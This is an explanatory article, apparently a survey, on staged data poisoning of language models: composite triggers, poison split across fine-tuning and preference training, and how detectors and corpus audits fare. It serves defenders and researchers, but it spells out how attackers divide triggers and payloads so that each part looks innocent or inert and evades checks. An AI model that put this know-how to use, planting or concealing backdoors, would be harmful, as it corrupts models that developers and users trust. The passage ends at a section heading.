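# Detecting staged data poisoning whose parts look harmless on their own

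## What is staged data poisoning, and what does a corpus audit check?

Data poisoning means adding or altering training data so that a machine-learning model trained on it behaves as an attacker wants. In staged data poisoning, the attacker splits the poisoned data across different batches, sources or training stages, and the effect depends on the combination. A corpus audit is any systematic check of the training data, before or after a developer uses it. Most audits examine one part of the data at a time, and a single part of a staged attack may look harmless on its own.

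Data poisoning is older than large language models. *Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) illustrates it with an attack on a spam filter that researchers described in 2008. Without changing the filter's program, a dishonest company floods a customer with spam that contains a competitor's name. The filter learns from these examples to treat the name as a sign of spam, and it discards the competitor's real offers.

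### Training stages and their data

A language model learns in several training stages, each with its own data. In pretraining, it learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in text. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US standards institute NIST, describes this text as a large quantity of low-quality raw internet data. Much of it comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, or from filtered corpora drawn from it, such as FineWeb.

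Supervised fine-tuning comes next. It uses a much smaller, higher-quality dataset of prompts paired with good responses, which human annotators write or other AI models help produce. Training makes the model more likely to give each of those responses.

The next stages use preference data: a prompt x with two responses, one preferred (y⁺) and one rejected (y⁻). Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, set out two common routes. One begins with reward modelling, which trains a separate model to give each response a score r. The training assumes that

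P(y⁺ beats y⁻) = σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)),

where σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Reinforcement learning then pushes the language model towards high-scoring responses, with a penalty for drifting too far from the fine-tuned version. The other route, direct preference optimization (DPO), skips the reward model and adjusts the language model on the pairs themselves. "Preference training" covers both. Some reinforcement learning instead scores responses by fixed rules, such as whether an answer is correct, and then no outsider's preference labels enter at all.

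Current pipelines can be longer than this. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026), on a fully open model, lists six stages, including "mid-training" and an extension to longer texts, and the model's developers released the data mixtures. Commercial developers disclose less, but enough to show that the data pass through many people and organizations. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports more than 10 trillion tokens of text. The sources are public datasets, licensed and other private datasets, the company's own web crawl, chats and coding sessions that users allowed it to use, output from other AI models, and physical texts. For two later models, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) adds crowd workers, who come through data-work platforms and do tasks such as choosing between responses.

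Researchers disagree about how exposed the later stages are. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, assume that outsiders can reach only the pretraining data, because developers usually curate the rest privately. Sanderson and colleagues answer that developers often buy or borrow fine-tuning and preference data from third parties whose honesty they cannot fully verify. The two positions are compatible because they apply to different attackers. Any stranger can post text on the web, but poisoning preference data generally requires becoming or compromising a supplier. Strangers can also poison pretraining data without having their own website. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) examines text that attackers place on other people's pages.

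### Backdoors, triggers and payloads

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that a model shows only under a certain condition. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to answer in German when the prompt contained a particular user name and in English otherwise. The name is the trigger, the input condition that activates the backdoor. The German answer is the payload, the output or action that the backdoor produces. In a real attack, the payload would be harmful. Some authors call the trigger a "backdoor pattern", and "trojan" means nearly the same as "backdoor".

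The attack success rate measures how well a backdoor works:

attack success rate = triggered test inputs that produce the payload ÷ all triggered test inputs.

In the German case it reached 72.0%, while prompts without the name produced no German. Rates from different studies are not always comparable. For instance, Hu and colleagues report 92.7% for their largest model, but they count a prompt as a success if at least one of 32 attempts produces the payload.

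Backdoors are the main reason to audit the corpus as well as the finished model, because someone who does not know the trigger can run ordinary tests for a long time and see a normal model. In the same experiments, the poisoned version of that model averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks after pretraining, and the unpoisoned version averaged 58.3%.

### Four things an attacker can divide

The trigger can be composite, meaning it has several keys that must all be present. For example, the German backdoor might require both the user name and a certain kind of question. Banerjee and Aarne (2026) point out in *AI Integrity*, a policy report on secret modifications to AI systems, that an attacker would want this because the backdoor stays dormant throughout testing if one key never occurs in the developer's test environment.

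An attacker can also keep part of the payload out of the training data. Hu and colleagues trained models to issue a command that fetches a program from a server and runs it. The training data contained the command, but the program stayed on the server, where an attacker could rewrite it after the model's release. Even a perfect audit of that corpus could find only the command.

An attacker can also split the poison across training stages. Sanderson and colleagues put some in the fine-tuning data and some in the preference data. Different teams may handle those datasets, and a team that checks only its own can see only that part of the poison.

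Finally, the poison can arrive on different dates or from different sources within a single stage. Anthropic's crawl for Claude Opus 5 ran from March 2024 to July 2026, which gives an attacker plenty of time to post the parts separately. But an attacker who needs several parts needs at least some copies of each to reach the training data, and crawled pages can be lost before then. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) traced the output of Nepenthes, a tool that traps web crawlers in a maze of generated pages. Common Crawl captured 53 pages from one such maze in four crawls during 2025, and only one of them appeared in FineWeb.

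These divisions are independent. An attacker can put a whole composite trigger in one file or deliver a simple trigger in fifty instalments. Poisoning is staged only when it is divided across stages, dates or sources. Dividing the trigger or the payload still matters because it gives the attacker pieces that can be delivered separately and mean little on their own.

### Two meanings of "harmless on its own"

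Papers on these attacks often describe the parts as harmless or negligible when taken alone. This can mean that the text looks innocent, so a competent reader would pass it, or that the part is inert, so a model trained with it as the only poison shows no measurable change. Neither property implies the other, and published experiments include all four combinations.

| | Inert alone | Effective alone |
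|---|---|---|
| Text looks innocent | 5,000 lists of numbers, after which Qwen3-8B never answers in German (Clarke and colleagues) | 50,000 or more such lists, from which a different small model, Gemma-3-4b-it, does learn to answer in German (Clarke and colleagues) |
| Text is openly harmful | Examples of compliance with dangerous requests, when clean preference training follows: success rate near zero (Sanderson and colleagues) | The same kind of examples, when the test comes before preference training: success rate above 90% (Sanderson and colleagues) |

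To make the lists of numbers, Clarke and colleagues told a copy of Qwen3-8B to respond only in German, then had it continue number sequences for prompts that contained the user name. They kept only replies that were lists of integers, so the data contained no German words. Traits can still pass between copies of the same model through such unrelated data, which is called subliminal learning. Fine-tuning on the 5,000 lists alone produced no German. The 72.0% rate appeared only after the researchers mixed in 100,000 clean lists, which the ordinary model had written for prompts without the name. Longer training on the poison alone did not reproduce the effect, and twenty times as much poison without clean data gave at most 4.0%.

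Their proposed explanation is that in the poison the task (continuing numbers) and the name always occur together, so training cannot tell which of them goes with German. It settles on the task, and since ordinary conversation does not involve number sequences, nothing shows. Clean lists rule the task out and leave the name. A simple regression model puts the fraction of the trait that comes through at

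L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c)),

where n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples and q, between 0 and 1, is how closely the clean task resembles the poisoned one. The constants a and c express how strongly training resists tying the trait to the task and to the name, with a much the smaller. With the values the researchers chose for illustration (a = 50, c = 1,500) and 5,000 poisoned examples, L is about 0.03 without clean data and about 0.76 with 100,000 closely matching examples. If the clean data are unrelated (q = 0), L stays at 0.03 however many there are.

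That matches the broad pattern of the results, though the formula does not explain why Gemma could learn from poison alone. Apart from a small image classifier, the experiments cover only fine-tuning of two small models, not pretraining. Replacing all the clean lists with general instruction data also removed the German effect entirely. Still, the finding undermines the obvious test of training a small model on a suspicious batch to see what happens. The batch in this attack would pass that test, and the data that complete the attack are clean.

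"Alone" is therefore also ambiguous. Clarke and colleagues mean that the model trained on nothing else. Sanderson and colleagues train the model on clean data at every stage, and by "alone" they mean that no second set of poison is added. They call the false reassurance from testing each poison this way the "single-attacker illusion". In one of their pipelines, the fine-tuning poison and the preference poison each had little effect separately, but the attack worked when both were present. Results also depend on when the model is tested. Hu and colleagues put all their poison into pretraining, yet the attack success rate stayed low until clean fine-tuning had taught the model the format of a conversation.

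An auditor who reads the data will miss a part whose text is innocent, and one who experiments on one part at a time will miss a part that has no effect on its own. A reader can still catch an inert part if its text is suspicious. The fine-tuning examples of Sanderson and colleagues, for instance, pair dangerous requests with compliant answers, and anyone who read them would object. A part that is innocent in text and inert in effect is hard for both auditors to detect.

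### Three families of audit

Content checks judge data by its content or statistics, usually one document at a time. Anthropic's system card mentions two routine filtering methods, deduplication and classification. Security researchers add outlier detection, which looks for examples unlike the rest of their class. Cinà and colleagues explain that this relies on a trade-off between strength and stealth, because a poisoned example has to differ from its neighbours to change the model much. A part that does nothing until another part arrives may avoid this trade-off, since it has no effect of its own to hide. Scale is also a problem, because as few as 250 documents have been enough to plant a backdoor in pretraining. Filters for surface quality miss even crude material. In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, 93.6% of the code from one poisoning tool survived a reproduced filtering pipeline, although 66.5%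 of the audited samples had defects.

Data attribution works in the other direction, starting from something the model did and estimating which training examples caused it. One way is to calculate how the output would change if an example counted for slightly more or less. Attribution can in principle catch parts that look innocent, but somebody must first observe the bad behaviour, which a backdoor is designed to prevent. It also makes more sense to attribute staged poisoning to groups of examples than to single ones, because the effect comes from the combination. The number of possible groups grows quickly with group size. A corpus that arrives in 1,000 batches contains 499,500 pairs of batches and about 166 million triples.

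Provenance checks establish who supplied a piece of data, when, and whether anyone has changed it since. In the simplest version, which Vassilev and colleagues recommend for web-scale datasets, the publisher releases cryptographic hashes (short fingerprints of each file) so that anyone who downloads the data can confirm that it hasn't changed. Broader records of who handled which data let a developer trace a bad batch to its supplier and remove everything else that supplier provided. Provenance is the most promising family of checks against staged poisoning because it can work even when each part neither looks nor acts harmful on its own. However, these records don't show whether the data was clean at its origin. If a stranger planted text on a page before the publisher hashed it, the page will still match its hash.

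Software supply-chain attacks, such as the 2024 attack on the compression library XZ Utils, are a useful comparison because they show in detail how reviewers accepted the parts of an attack one at a time, and because AI development inherits many of the same weaknesses, as Vassilev and colleagues note. The analogy is weak for inspection. A reviewer can read the explicit logic in code, but a model learns its behaviour from data, as Banerjee and Aarne stress, and no document in the corpus has to state what the parts will do together.

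## How does a backdoor that needs several parts at once work?

A composite trigger activates a backdoor only when all of its keys are present (a logical AND), so an input that contains only some of them gets a normal answer. In a multi-trigger backdoor, the attacker plants several triggers, and any one of them is enough (a logical OR). *BackdoorLLM* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of backdoor attacks on language models, built both kinds from the same three triggers. Each poisoned prompt contains all three triggers in the composite version and one, picked at random, in the multi-trigger version.

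A tester is much less likely to trigger an AND backdoor by accident than an OR backdoor. Suppose each of two keys appears by chance in 1% of test prompts, independently of the other. In a run of 10,000 prompts, the OR backdoor would activate about 199 times and the AND backdoor about once. The AND backdoor is also harder for the attacker to use, because somebody has to get both keys into the same prompt.

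An OR backdoor gives the attacker redundancy, because any one of its triggers can activate it. Li, He and colleagues (2024), in *Shortcuts Everywhere and Nowhere*, planted up to ten triggers in one image dataset and retested eight defences designed for single triggers. None of the four removal methods fully eliminated any of the ten triggers, and none of the four detection methods accurately identified the attack's target.

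### From images to language models

Composite triggers began in image recognition. In 2020, Lin and colleagues built backdoors triggered by combinations of ordinary picture content, such as two particular people in the same photograph, so that neither part looked out of place. In the same year, Xie and colleagues divided a visual pattern among several participants in federated learning, where many parties train a shared model on their own data and send in only the resulting updates. Each malicious participant trained on one fragment of the pattern, paired with the wrong label. The whole pattern then activated the backdoor, although no participant's data had contained it. A single fragment could sometimes activate the backdoor too, so the attack did not always need every part.

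Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) brought the idea to language models in *Composite Backdoor Attacks Against Large Language Models*. Earlier attacks on text had combined several common words within one sentence. Huang and colleagues instead put one key in the prompt's instruction, which describes the task, and another in its input, the text to work on.

In their scenario, the attacker trains a model and offers it to others, so the attacker controls both the training data and the training process. They fine-tuned five open models of 6 to 7 billion parameters (LLaMA-7B, LLaMA2-7B, OPT-6.7B, GPT-J-6B and BLOOM-7B) on three text datasets. For the Emotion dataset, where the task is to name the feeling in a short message, the payload was the answer "joy" whatever the message said. For a hate-speech dataset, it was a verdict of "normal", and for general instructions, it was a malicious link at the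 end of the reply. All the keys were common English words.

Besides the attack success rate, they measured how often the backdoor activated when it should have stayed dormant:

false triggered rate = incomplete-trigger test inputs that produce the payload ÷ all incomplete-trigger test inputs,

leaving out inputs for which the payload happens to be the right answer. The best-known result is for LLaMA-7B on the Emotion dataset. With fully poisoned examples equal to 3% of the training set, the attack success rate was 100%, and the false triggered rate was at most 2.06% across seven kinds of incomplete trigger. Accuracy on clean messages was 93.03%, slightly above the unpoisoned model's 91.97%.

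The unpoisoned model wrongly answered "joy" on 2.17% to 2.97% of the same incomplete inputs, so the 2.06% is ordinary classifier error. A tester who came across one key by accident would have seen nothing unusual.

At 10% poisoning, all five models reached close to 100% success on all three datasets, with almost no false triggering. Results at lower rates were erratic. At 1%, LLaMA-7B reached only 28.1%. BLOOM-7B fell from 94.5% to 76.7% when poisoning rose from 3% to 5%, and LLaMA-30B fell from 96.5% to 50.3% over the same range, then reached 100% at 10%. Huang and colleagues suspect that the models sometimes learn too strongly when not to activate the backdoor. Chance differences between training runs could also explain part of the variation, since they describe repeating the evaluation three times but don't mention repeating the training.

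They also found that larger models in the LLaMA family needed more poison for stable results: about 3% for 7 billion parameters, 5% for 13 billion and 10% for 30 billion. This should reassure defenders only if it holds beyond fine-tuning on one small dataset, which they did not test.

### Why the training data needed incomplete triggers

If two keys appear in the training data only together, and always with the payload, nothing in the data teaches the model to require both. The German backdoor of Clarke and colleagues had the same ambiguity, because its training data did not show whether the user name or the number task went with German. Huang and colleagues therefore added examples that pair an incomplete or misplaced trigger with a normal answer. They also trained LLaMA-7B without some or all of these examples, which shows what each group contributes. The figures below are false triggered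 rates on the Emotion dataset at 10% poisoning.

| Test input contains | Trained with no incomplete examples | Trained with single-key examples added | Trained with single-key and misplaced-key examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction key alone | 1.86% | 2.37% | 1.42% |
| Input key alone | 99.96% | 2.61% | 1.66% |
| Both keys in the instruction | 95.22% | 44.25% | 1.42% |
| Both keys in the input | 100.00% | 22.62% | 1.74% |
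| Both keys, places swapped | 93.95% | 3.01% | 1.23% |

When the training data had no examples containing only one of the two keys, the model responded to the input key and ignored the instruction key, so the composite trigger worked as a one-word trigger. Adding single-key examples fixed this, but the backdoor still often activated when both keys were in the same part of the prompt, an arrangement that did not occur in the training data.

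Something similar happened when one key was a word and the other a coloured patch in an image. The patch alone almost never triggered the backdoor, but the word alone sometimes did so more than 60% of the time. A composite trigger therefore requires all its parts only to the extent that the model learned this from its training data. If the attacker doesn't train the model well enough on this requirement, ordinary users may set off the backdoor.

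### How many kinds there are, and what an auditor could find

Each of n keys is either present or absent, which gives 2ⁿ combinations. One of these has no keys and is ordinary text, and one has all the keys and is the full trigger. The rest are incomplete:

C(n,1) + C(n,2) + … + C(n,n−1) = 2ⁿ − 2,

where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k keys out of n. Two keys give 2 kinds of incomplete trigger, three give 6, five give 30 and ten give 1,022.

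The formula assumes that each key can appear in only one place, but in text a key can appear in several. If each of two keys can be in the instruction, in the input or absent, there are 3 × 3 = 9 arrangements. Removing the empty one and the correct one leaves 7, which are the kinds Huang and colleagues tested. They needed only five of these in the training data, so these counts are best read as an upper limit on how many kinds the training data needs. Still, they concede that with many prompt parts an attacker would struggle to prevent every false activation.

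These incomplete examples add to the amount of data the attacker must contribute. The Emotion training set has 16,000 messages, so 3% poisoning means 480 fully poisoned examples. Each of the five incomplete kinds also had 480 examples, which adds 2,400 more. The total is 2,880 examples, or 18% of the original dataset's size, but the 3% figure covers only the 480 fully poisoned ones. Using fewer incomplete examples does not work well. Halving their number for GPT-J-6B raised one of the false triggered rates from about 3% to 35%.

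An auditor who had this dataset could look for the poisoning through word frequency or through the instructions. Each key occurs in five of the six added groups, or about 2,400 of 18,880 examples. That is one in eight, which is unusually often for a particular adverb in short personal messages. The instructions are an even better clue, because every clean example in the Emotion data has exactly the same one. Sorting the examples by instruction would put all the fully poisoned ones in a small group of exceptions. This would not work on general instruction data, where the instructions vary.

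The incomplete examples would also make the backdoor harder to find with some statistical checks. Of the added examples that contain a given key, only one in five is fully poisoned, so a check that tests words one at a time finds a weakened link between the word and the answer. The link is also weakened for pairs of words, because the two keys occur together in four of the six groups and only one of those groups has the payload. The link is perfect only when both keys are in their proper positions. An auditor who does not know what to look for would have to count combinations of words and positions, and the number of combinations grows much faster than the number of words.

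All of this is inference from the experiment's design. Huang and colleagues gave the attacker control of the training process, so nobody else sees the training data in their scenario, and they did not test any audit of that data.

### The trigger is split in use, but not in the corpus

Every fully poisoned example in this study is a single document that contains both keys and the payload. A person reading one would typically see a sad message labelled "joy", or a helpful answer that ends in a suspicious link. One mislabelled message could pass as an honest mistake, but a few hundred of these documents repeat the same pairing of keys and payload.

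The backdoor's keys are split across parts of the prompt at the time of use. An application's developer might write the instruction while a user supplies the input, and neither text alone activates the backdoor. Scattering the keys also spreads out the disturbance they cause. Huang and colleagues measured the change in perplexity, which is roughly how surprising a text is to a language model. In the Emotion instruction, one key raised perplexity by about 505 and two keys raised it by about 1,601. The advantage disappeared when they measured the whole prompt, where scattered keys raised perplexity by 27.0 and two keys in the same part raised it by 22.3 or 30.5, depending on the part. Scattering therefore makes the keys harder to detect only if a checker examines the parts separately.

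The incomplete examples are as harmless as they look. They contain none of the payload and only restrict when it appears. Removing all of them would leave the backdoor in place and make it easier to trigger by accident, while removing the fully poisoned examples would remove the attack. So the study does not show that a corpus of harmless parts can carry a backdoor. The number lists of Clarke and colleagues come closer to showing this, because nothing in those documents displays the harmful behaviour. In the work of Xie and colleagues, no participant's data contained the whole trigger, but each fragment came with a wrong label that an inspector could have seen.

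The composite attack in *BackdoorLLM* also puts all the triggers and the compliant answer together in each poisoned example. For the version that makes a model comply with dangerous requests, Li, Huang and colleagues used 400 harmful requests with the triggers and compliant answers, and 400 without triggers and with refusals.

A payload can be at least partly divided within the training data. In *TrojanPuzzle*, Aghakhani, Dai and colleagues (2023) trained code-suggestion models to propose insecure code while leaving an identifiable part of that code out of the poisoned data, so a filter searching for the known insecure code would find no match. Leaving it out weakened the attack, which succeeded on 20.4% of relevant prompts, compared with 41.9% when the poisoned data contained the code openly.

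### How detectors perform on composite triggers

Tests of defences now regularly include composite triggers. For example, *FedGraph* (2026) evaluates a defence for federated fine-tuning against both composite and multi-trigger attacks. Most available results concern a finished model or the prompts that users send to it.

*LoRAScan* (Obidov and Guo, 2026) reports the strongest recent figures for checking prompts. Its method protects a model customized with a LoRA adapter, a small set of added weights that people often download from strangers. Before deployment, the defender runs 40 clean prompts and picks the 5% of the adapter's attachment points whose activity varies least. A trigger tends to cause a large spike at these points, concentrated on a few words, and the method rejects any prompt that produces one. Across 75 adapters and five kinds of attack, it rejected 98.49% of triggered prompts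 and accepted 96.59% of clean ones.

Obidov and Guo give no separate detection rate for composite triggers, but their totals imply that it was at least about 92%. The test had 12,475 triggered prompts, divided evenly among the attacks, so 2,495 were composite. The method missed about 188 triggered prompts in total, so it could not have missed more composite prompts than that.

The same reasoning applies to the competing detectors wherever their pooled results are extreme. ConfGuard, which flags abnormally confident output, caught every triggered prompt when the payload was a refusal, including prompts with composite triggers. When the payload was negative sentiment, it caught none on four of the five models. BEAT, which checks whether a prompt changes the model's response to a harmful test request, caught almost none of the refusal backdoors. Both detectors' results depended heavily on the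 type of payload, whatever the trigger was made of.

All these numbers may reflect an easier task than detecting a true AND, because some of the "composite" backdoors in these tests may behave like single-key ones. The adapters come from the *BackdoorLLM* benchmark, which describes no training examples with incomplete triggers. *BackdoorLLM* reports success rates with the full trigger and with no trigger, but not with one key out of three. In Huang and colleagues' experiment, a model trained without incomplete-trigger examples activated on a single key 99.96% of the time.

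Older prompt filters did badly against the 2023 attack, whose training data did include incomplete triggers. ONION, which deletes words that make a sentence markedly less fluent, removed none of the instruction keys and 12.1% of the input keys. IMBERT, which removes words that receive unusual attention inside the model, left the attack success rate above 95%.

Other detectors scan the finished model without waiting for a triggered prompt. Many rely on trigger inversion, a search for an input that produces the hidden behaviour. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, call this arguably the most successful approach in the competitions of TrojAI, a multi-year programme of the US intelligence research agency IARPA. A composite trigger makes the search harder in two ways. First, there are more candidates to search, since a vocabulary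 of 50,000 words gives 50,000 candidates for a single key but 2.5 billion ordered pairs. Second, practical methods avoid trying every candidate by keeping any change that slightly raises the probability of the payload, and a backdoor well trained to require every key should show no such rise until the last key is in place.

*BadLLM-TG* (2026), a defence that generates likely triggers, worked better against whole-sentence triggers than against single words. This is probably because part of a sentence can be enough to activate the backdoor, whereas a composite trigger needs all its parts. The defence was tested on word, sentence, syntax and style triggers, but not on composite ones. *CSO-LLM* (2026), another inversion method, reports detection results for one word or one phrase at a time. Neither paper therefore gives good reason to expect its method to detect a backdoor that needs several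 parts at once.

BAIT, a scanner that Shen and colleagues published in 2025, avoids the problem by searching for the output the attacker wants instead of the trigger, so the number of keys should matter less. Reese and colleagues report that its tests included composite backdoors. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) summarizes BAIT's results as an average ROC-AUC of 0.98 across 153 models and six types of attack, compared with about 0.61 for earlier methods (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). The approach suits payloads with fixed wording, such as a link or a stock refusal. It is less clear how BAIT would find a backdoor that makes a model comply with any dangerous request, because the output would differ each time.

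Attempts to remove composite backdoors suggest that this distinction matters. Li, Huang and colleagues tested six removal defences on LLaMA-2-7B-Chat. When the composite trigger made the model refuse, the best defence, CleanGen, cut the attack success rate from 82.16% to 0.12%. When the trigger made the model comply with harmful requests, CleanGen cut the rate only from 84.85% to 53.54%, and the other five defences left it between 84% and 91%. (Their table of defences gives the undefended rate for compliance as 98.94% instead of 84.85%, but elsewhere they report 98.94% for a different task.) The difference between refusal and compliance was similar for single triggers.

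A trigger can also be hard to detect even if it doesn't need several keys. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026), detectors that monitor a model's internal activity did well on a simple trigger but worse on one that depended on biographical details about the user. Being hard to detect is different from requiring several keys at once, and few experiments separate the two.

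Training data audits have received much less attention. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and found that most tests used simple, visible patches as triggers. Nearly 60% of the defences work on a model after training, while less than 5% either act before training or are hybrids. Apart from some limited exploration, TrojAI also left searching a corpus for poisoned data outside its initial scope, because many organizations get their models from someone else and have little or no access to the training data.

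## What happens when poison is split across training stages?

Sanderson and colleagues tested an attack that, unlike the composite attacks, uses one simple trigger and splits the poisoned examples between the fine-tuning data and the preference data.

### The experiment

In Sanderson and colleagues' threat model, an attacker can replace a limited share of the examples at a training stage, and the developer trains on the altered data without suspecting anything. In one scenario, a single attacker poisons several stages with the same trigger. In the other, each stage has its own attacker with its own trigger, and no attacker knows the others' data, budgets or aims.

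The experiments used four open models: Llama-3 8B and three sizes of Qwen3, with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. The fine-tuning set had 24,500 examples: 20,000 general instructions and 4,500 harmful requests paired with refusals. The poison replaced the refusal with a harmful answer whenever the request contained the trigger, an ordinary English phrase. The preference data came from the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic dataset. In this data, the poison swapped the preferred and rejected responses on prompts with the trigger.

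After fine-tuning, the models went through one of three pipelines: DPO, reward modelling followed by reinforcement learning with proximal policy optimization (PPO), or DPO followed by PPO.

The researchers measured the attack success rate by inspecting replies to 250 held-out harmful requests. A reply that merely agreed to help counted as a success, so the rate doesn't measure how harmful the answers were. To measure that, they scored the replies with a reward model trained on clean data. If replies score lower when the prompt contains the trigger than when it doesn't, the backdoor is still having some effect.

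The poison percentages for fine-tuning are shares of the 4,500 refusal examples, not of the whole set, so 2% means 90 examples and 0.5% means about 22. For preference training, they are shares of the preference pairs.

### The single-attacker illusion

Right after fine-tuning on data with 2% poison, the attack success rate was above 90%, and the model still refused the same requests without the trigger. Clean preference training then cut the rate to near zero in all four models, with both DPO and PPO. Scores for triggered prompts also returned to about the same level as an unpoisoned model's. Poisoning the reward model's data instead, with clean fine-tuning, had no meaningful effect even at 5%.

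Sanderson and colleagues base their term "single-attacker illusion" on these results. It refers to the false reassurance from testing each attacker separately. The term fits the PPO results better than the DPO results, because testing the DPO attacker alone would already reveal a serious threat. That attacker succeeded on 92.8% of prompts after poisoning only 1.5% of the preference pairs, and on 100% after poisoning 2%.

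All of these measurements used the trigger, so any evaluator they mislead already knows it. The finding is therefore mostly a warning about threat assessment. A developer who uses separate studies of fine-tuning poison and preference poison to decide which datasets need protection could leave both under-protected.

### Additive and complementary effects

The main results, with attack success rates measured at the end of the pipeline, are as follows.

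| Pipeline | Fine-tuning poison | Preference poison | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, Qwen3 1.7B | up to 4% | none | 0% |
| DPO, Qwen3 1.7B | none | 1.5% | 92.8% |
| DPO, Qwen3 1.7B | 0.5% | 1% | 100% |
| DPO, Qwen3 1.7B | 2% | 0.5% | 60.8% |
| PPO, larger models | 2% | none | near zero |
| PPO, larger models | none | 5% | near zero |
| PPO, larger models | 2% | 5% | largely succeeds |
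| PPO, Qwen3 1.7B | 2% | up to 10% | no visible effect |

Write f(a, b) for the attack success rate with a share a of fine-tuning poison and a share b of preference poison. If two parts are additive in the arithmetic sense, then f(a, b) = f(a, 0) + f(0, b). If they are fully complementary, f(a, 0) and f(0, b) are both near zero while f(a, b) is high. The size of the combined effect, beyond what the parts achieve separately, is

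I = f(a, b) − f(a, 0) − f(0, b),

assuming that a model with no poison at all never produces the payload.

Sanderson and colleagues describe the DPO results as additive because poison at either stage strengthens the attack. They don't mean that the success rates sum, since fine-tuning poison followed by clean DPO had a 0% success rate. In their main comparison, which holds the total poison budget at 1.5%, splitting the poison across the two stages gave a 100% success rate, against 92.8% when all of it went into the preference data. The split attack also reached a high success rate earlier in training.

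A rate of 92.8% on 250 prompts is 232 prompts, so the two attacks differ by 18. That difference could be within the normal variation between training runs, and the researchers don't mention repeating the training with different random seeds. If 1% preference poison alone does no better than 1.5% alone, then the combined effect I is at least 100 − 0 − 92.8 = 7.2 percentage points. It could be much larger, but the equal-budget comparison can't show whether it is, because it changes both amounts of poison at once.

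The 1.5% total is also hard to interpret because it adds percentages of two different datasets. Half a percent of the refusal examples is about 22 items, while half a percent of the public harmlessness data, which has tens of thousands of pairs, is probably more than a hundred. The split attack therefore used fewer poisoned items and was still more successful, which makes the result somewhat stronger than the headline suggests. But splitting is no advantage in itself. Most of the effect came from the preference data, and with 2% fine-tuning poison and 0.5% preference poison, a larger nominal total, the rate was only 60.8%.

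The PPO results are much better evidence for a combined effect. Neither part worked alone, but the two together largely did, so I is close to the entire success rate. Scores from the clean reward model also support a combined effect. Across a grid of poison levels for Llama-3 8B, the scores for triggered and untriggered replies separated only when both datasets contained poison. With 5% of the preference data poisoned, about 22 poisoned fine-tuning examples were enough to separate them clearly.

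The smallest model resisted. Qwen3 1.7B showed no separation even with 10% of the preference pairs poisoned, which Sanderson and colleagues interpret as a threshold in model capacity. Three sizes of one model family and a single model from another are thin support for a claim about scale. (The caption of their grid of PPO success rates also attributes it to the 1.7B model, although the text uses the same grid to show the combination succeeding. The label is probably a mistake.)

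Their experiments don't establish why the two pipelines differ. One plausible reason is that DPO trains on responses already in the dataset, so a swapped pair directly makes the harmful response more likely. PPO trains on responses that the model writes itself. If the fine-tuned model always refuses, even a badly corrupted reward model has few harmful answers to reward. Poisoning the fine-tuning data makes the model produce those answers, and the corrupted reward model then reinforces them, whereas a clean one would train them away. This would explain why each part needs the other in the results. However, the researchers updated all of the model's weights for DPO and only a small LoRA adapter for PPO, which may account for part of the difference.

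### Did clean training erase the backdoor?

Sanderson and colleagues conclude that clean preference training deactivates a fine-tuning backdoor without eliminating it. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that the two parts of the poison work together. In the two-stage attacks, poisoned preference training replaced clean preference training, so no run suppressed the backdoor and then revived it. These runs show that fine-tuning poison helps a later attack, but they don't show that it survives a clean stage.

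The three-stage pipeline comes closer to testing survival, and its result suggests the opposite. When the researchers poisoned the fine-tuning data, ran clean DPO, and then ran PPO with 5% of the preference data poisoned, the last stage could not restore the backdoor. The clean DPO stage had acted as a filter. Poison in the DPO data survived to the end, as did poison spread over all three stages. The pattern was similar for Llama-3 8B and Qwen3 8B.

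In these experiments, training on one trustworthy preference dataset after the suspect stage removed most of the effect of earlier poison. This does not protect against poison in the preference dataset itself, so it is especially important to check where that dataset came from.

The scenario with two independent attackers suggests that a backdoor planted during fine-tuning can partly survive DPO, although the preference data in that run were also poisoned. With Llama-3 8B, 1% poison at each stage and different triggers, the average score after DPO was 1.14 for untriggered prompts, 0.44 for prompts with the fine-tuning trigger and −5.23 for prompts with the DPO trigger. When both triggers were present, the later poison dominated.

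Under PPO, the independent attackers' fine-tuning trigger caused no measurable shift in scores, and their other trigger caused a barely visible one. The different triggers may not be the whole explanation, because the poison levels were also lower than in the main PPO experiment (1% and 3%, against 2% and 5%). Still, Sanderson and colleagues obtained their strongest combined effect with a single attacker who used the same trigger in both stages. Independent attackers who happen to poison the same pipeline appear to be a much smaller danger than one attacker with access to two suppliers. A shared trigger also gives defenders a chance to detect the attack, because the same phrase has to appear in both datasets, next to bad answers in one and odd preferences in the other. A team that could see both datasets would have more evidence than two teams that each see one.

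### Harmless by effect, but not by content

The fine-tuning poison had no effect on its own, but its text was openly harmful, and its compliant answers were mixed in with examples meant to teach refusal. The preference poison is less conspicuous because both responses in a swapped pair were already in the dataset, and honest annotators sometimes prefer the worse one. A single swapped pair therefore looks like a labelling error, but hundreds that all contain the same phrase do not.

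Sanderson and colleagues ran no data filter, so it is unclear how much of their poison an ordinary content check would have caught. It might well have caught much of it, since dataset monitoring reliably found openly poisoned fine-tuning samples in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026). The poison there made up at least 3.125% of the data, though, while the 90 examples in the split attack are only 0.37% of the fine-tuning set. A filter that wrongly flags 1% of clean examples would mix those 90 with about 244 false alarms, but a reviewer could still read all the flagged examples in a day or two.

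To get past content checks too, an attacker would need parts whose text is harmless and whose effects survive the training between them.

### Splitting poison between pretraining and later stages

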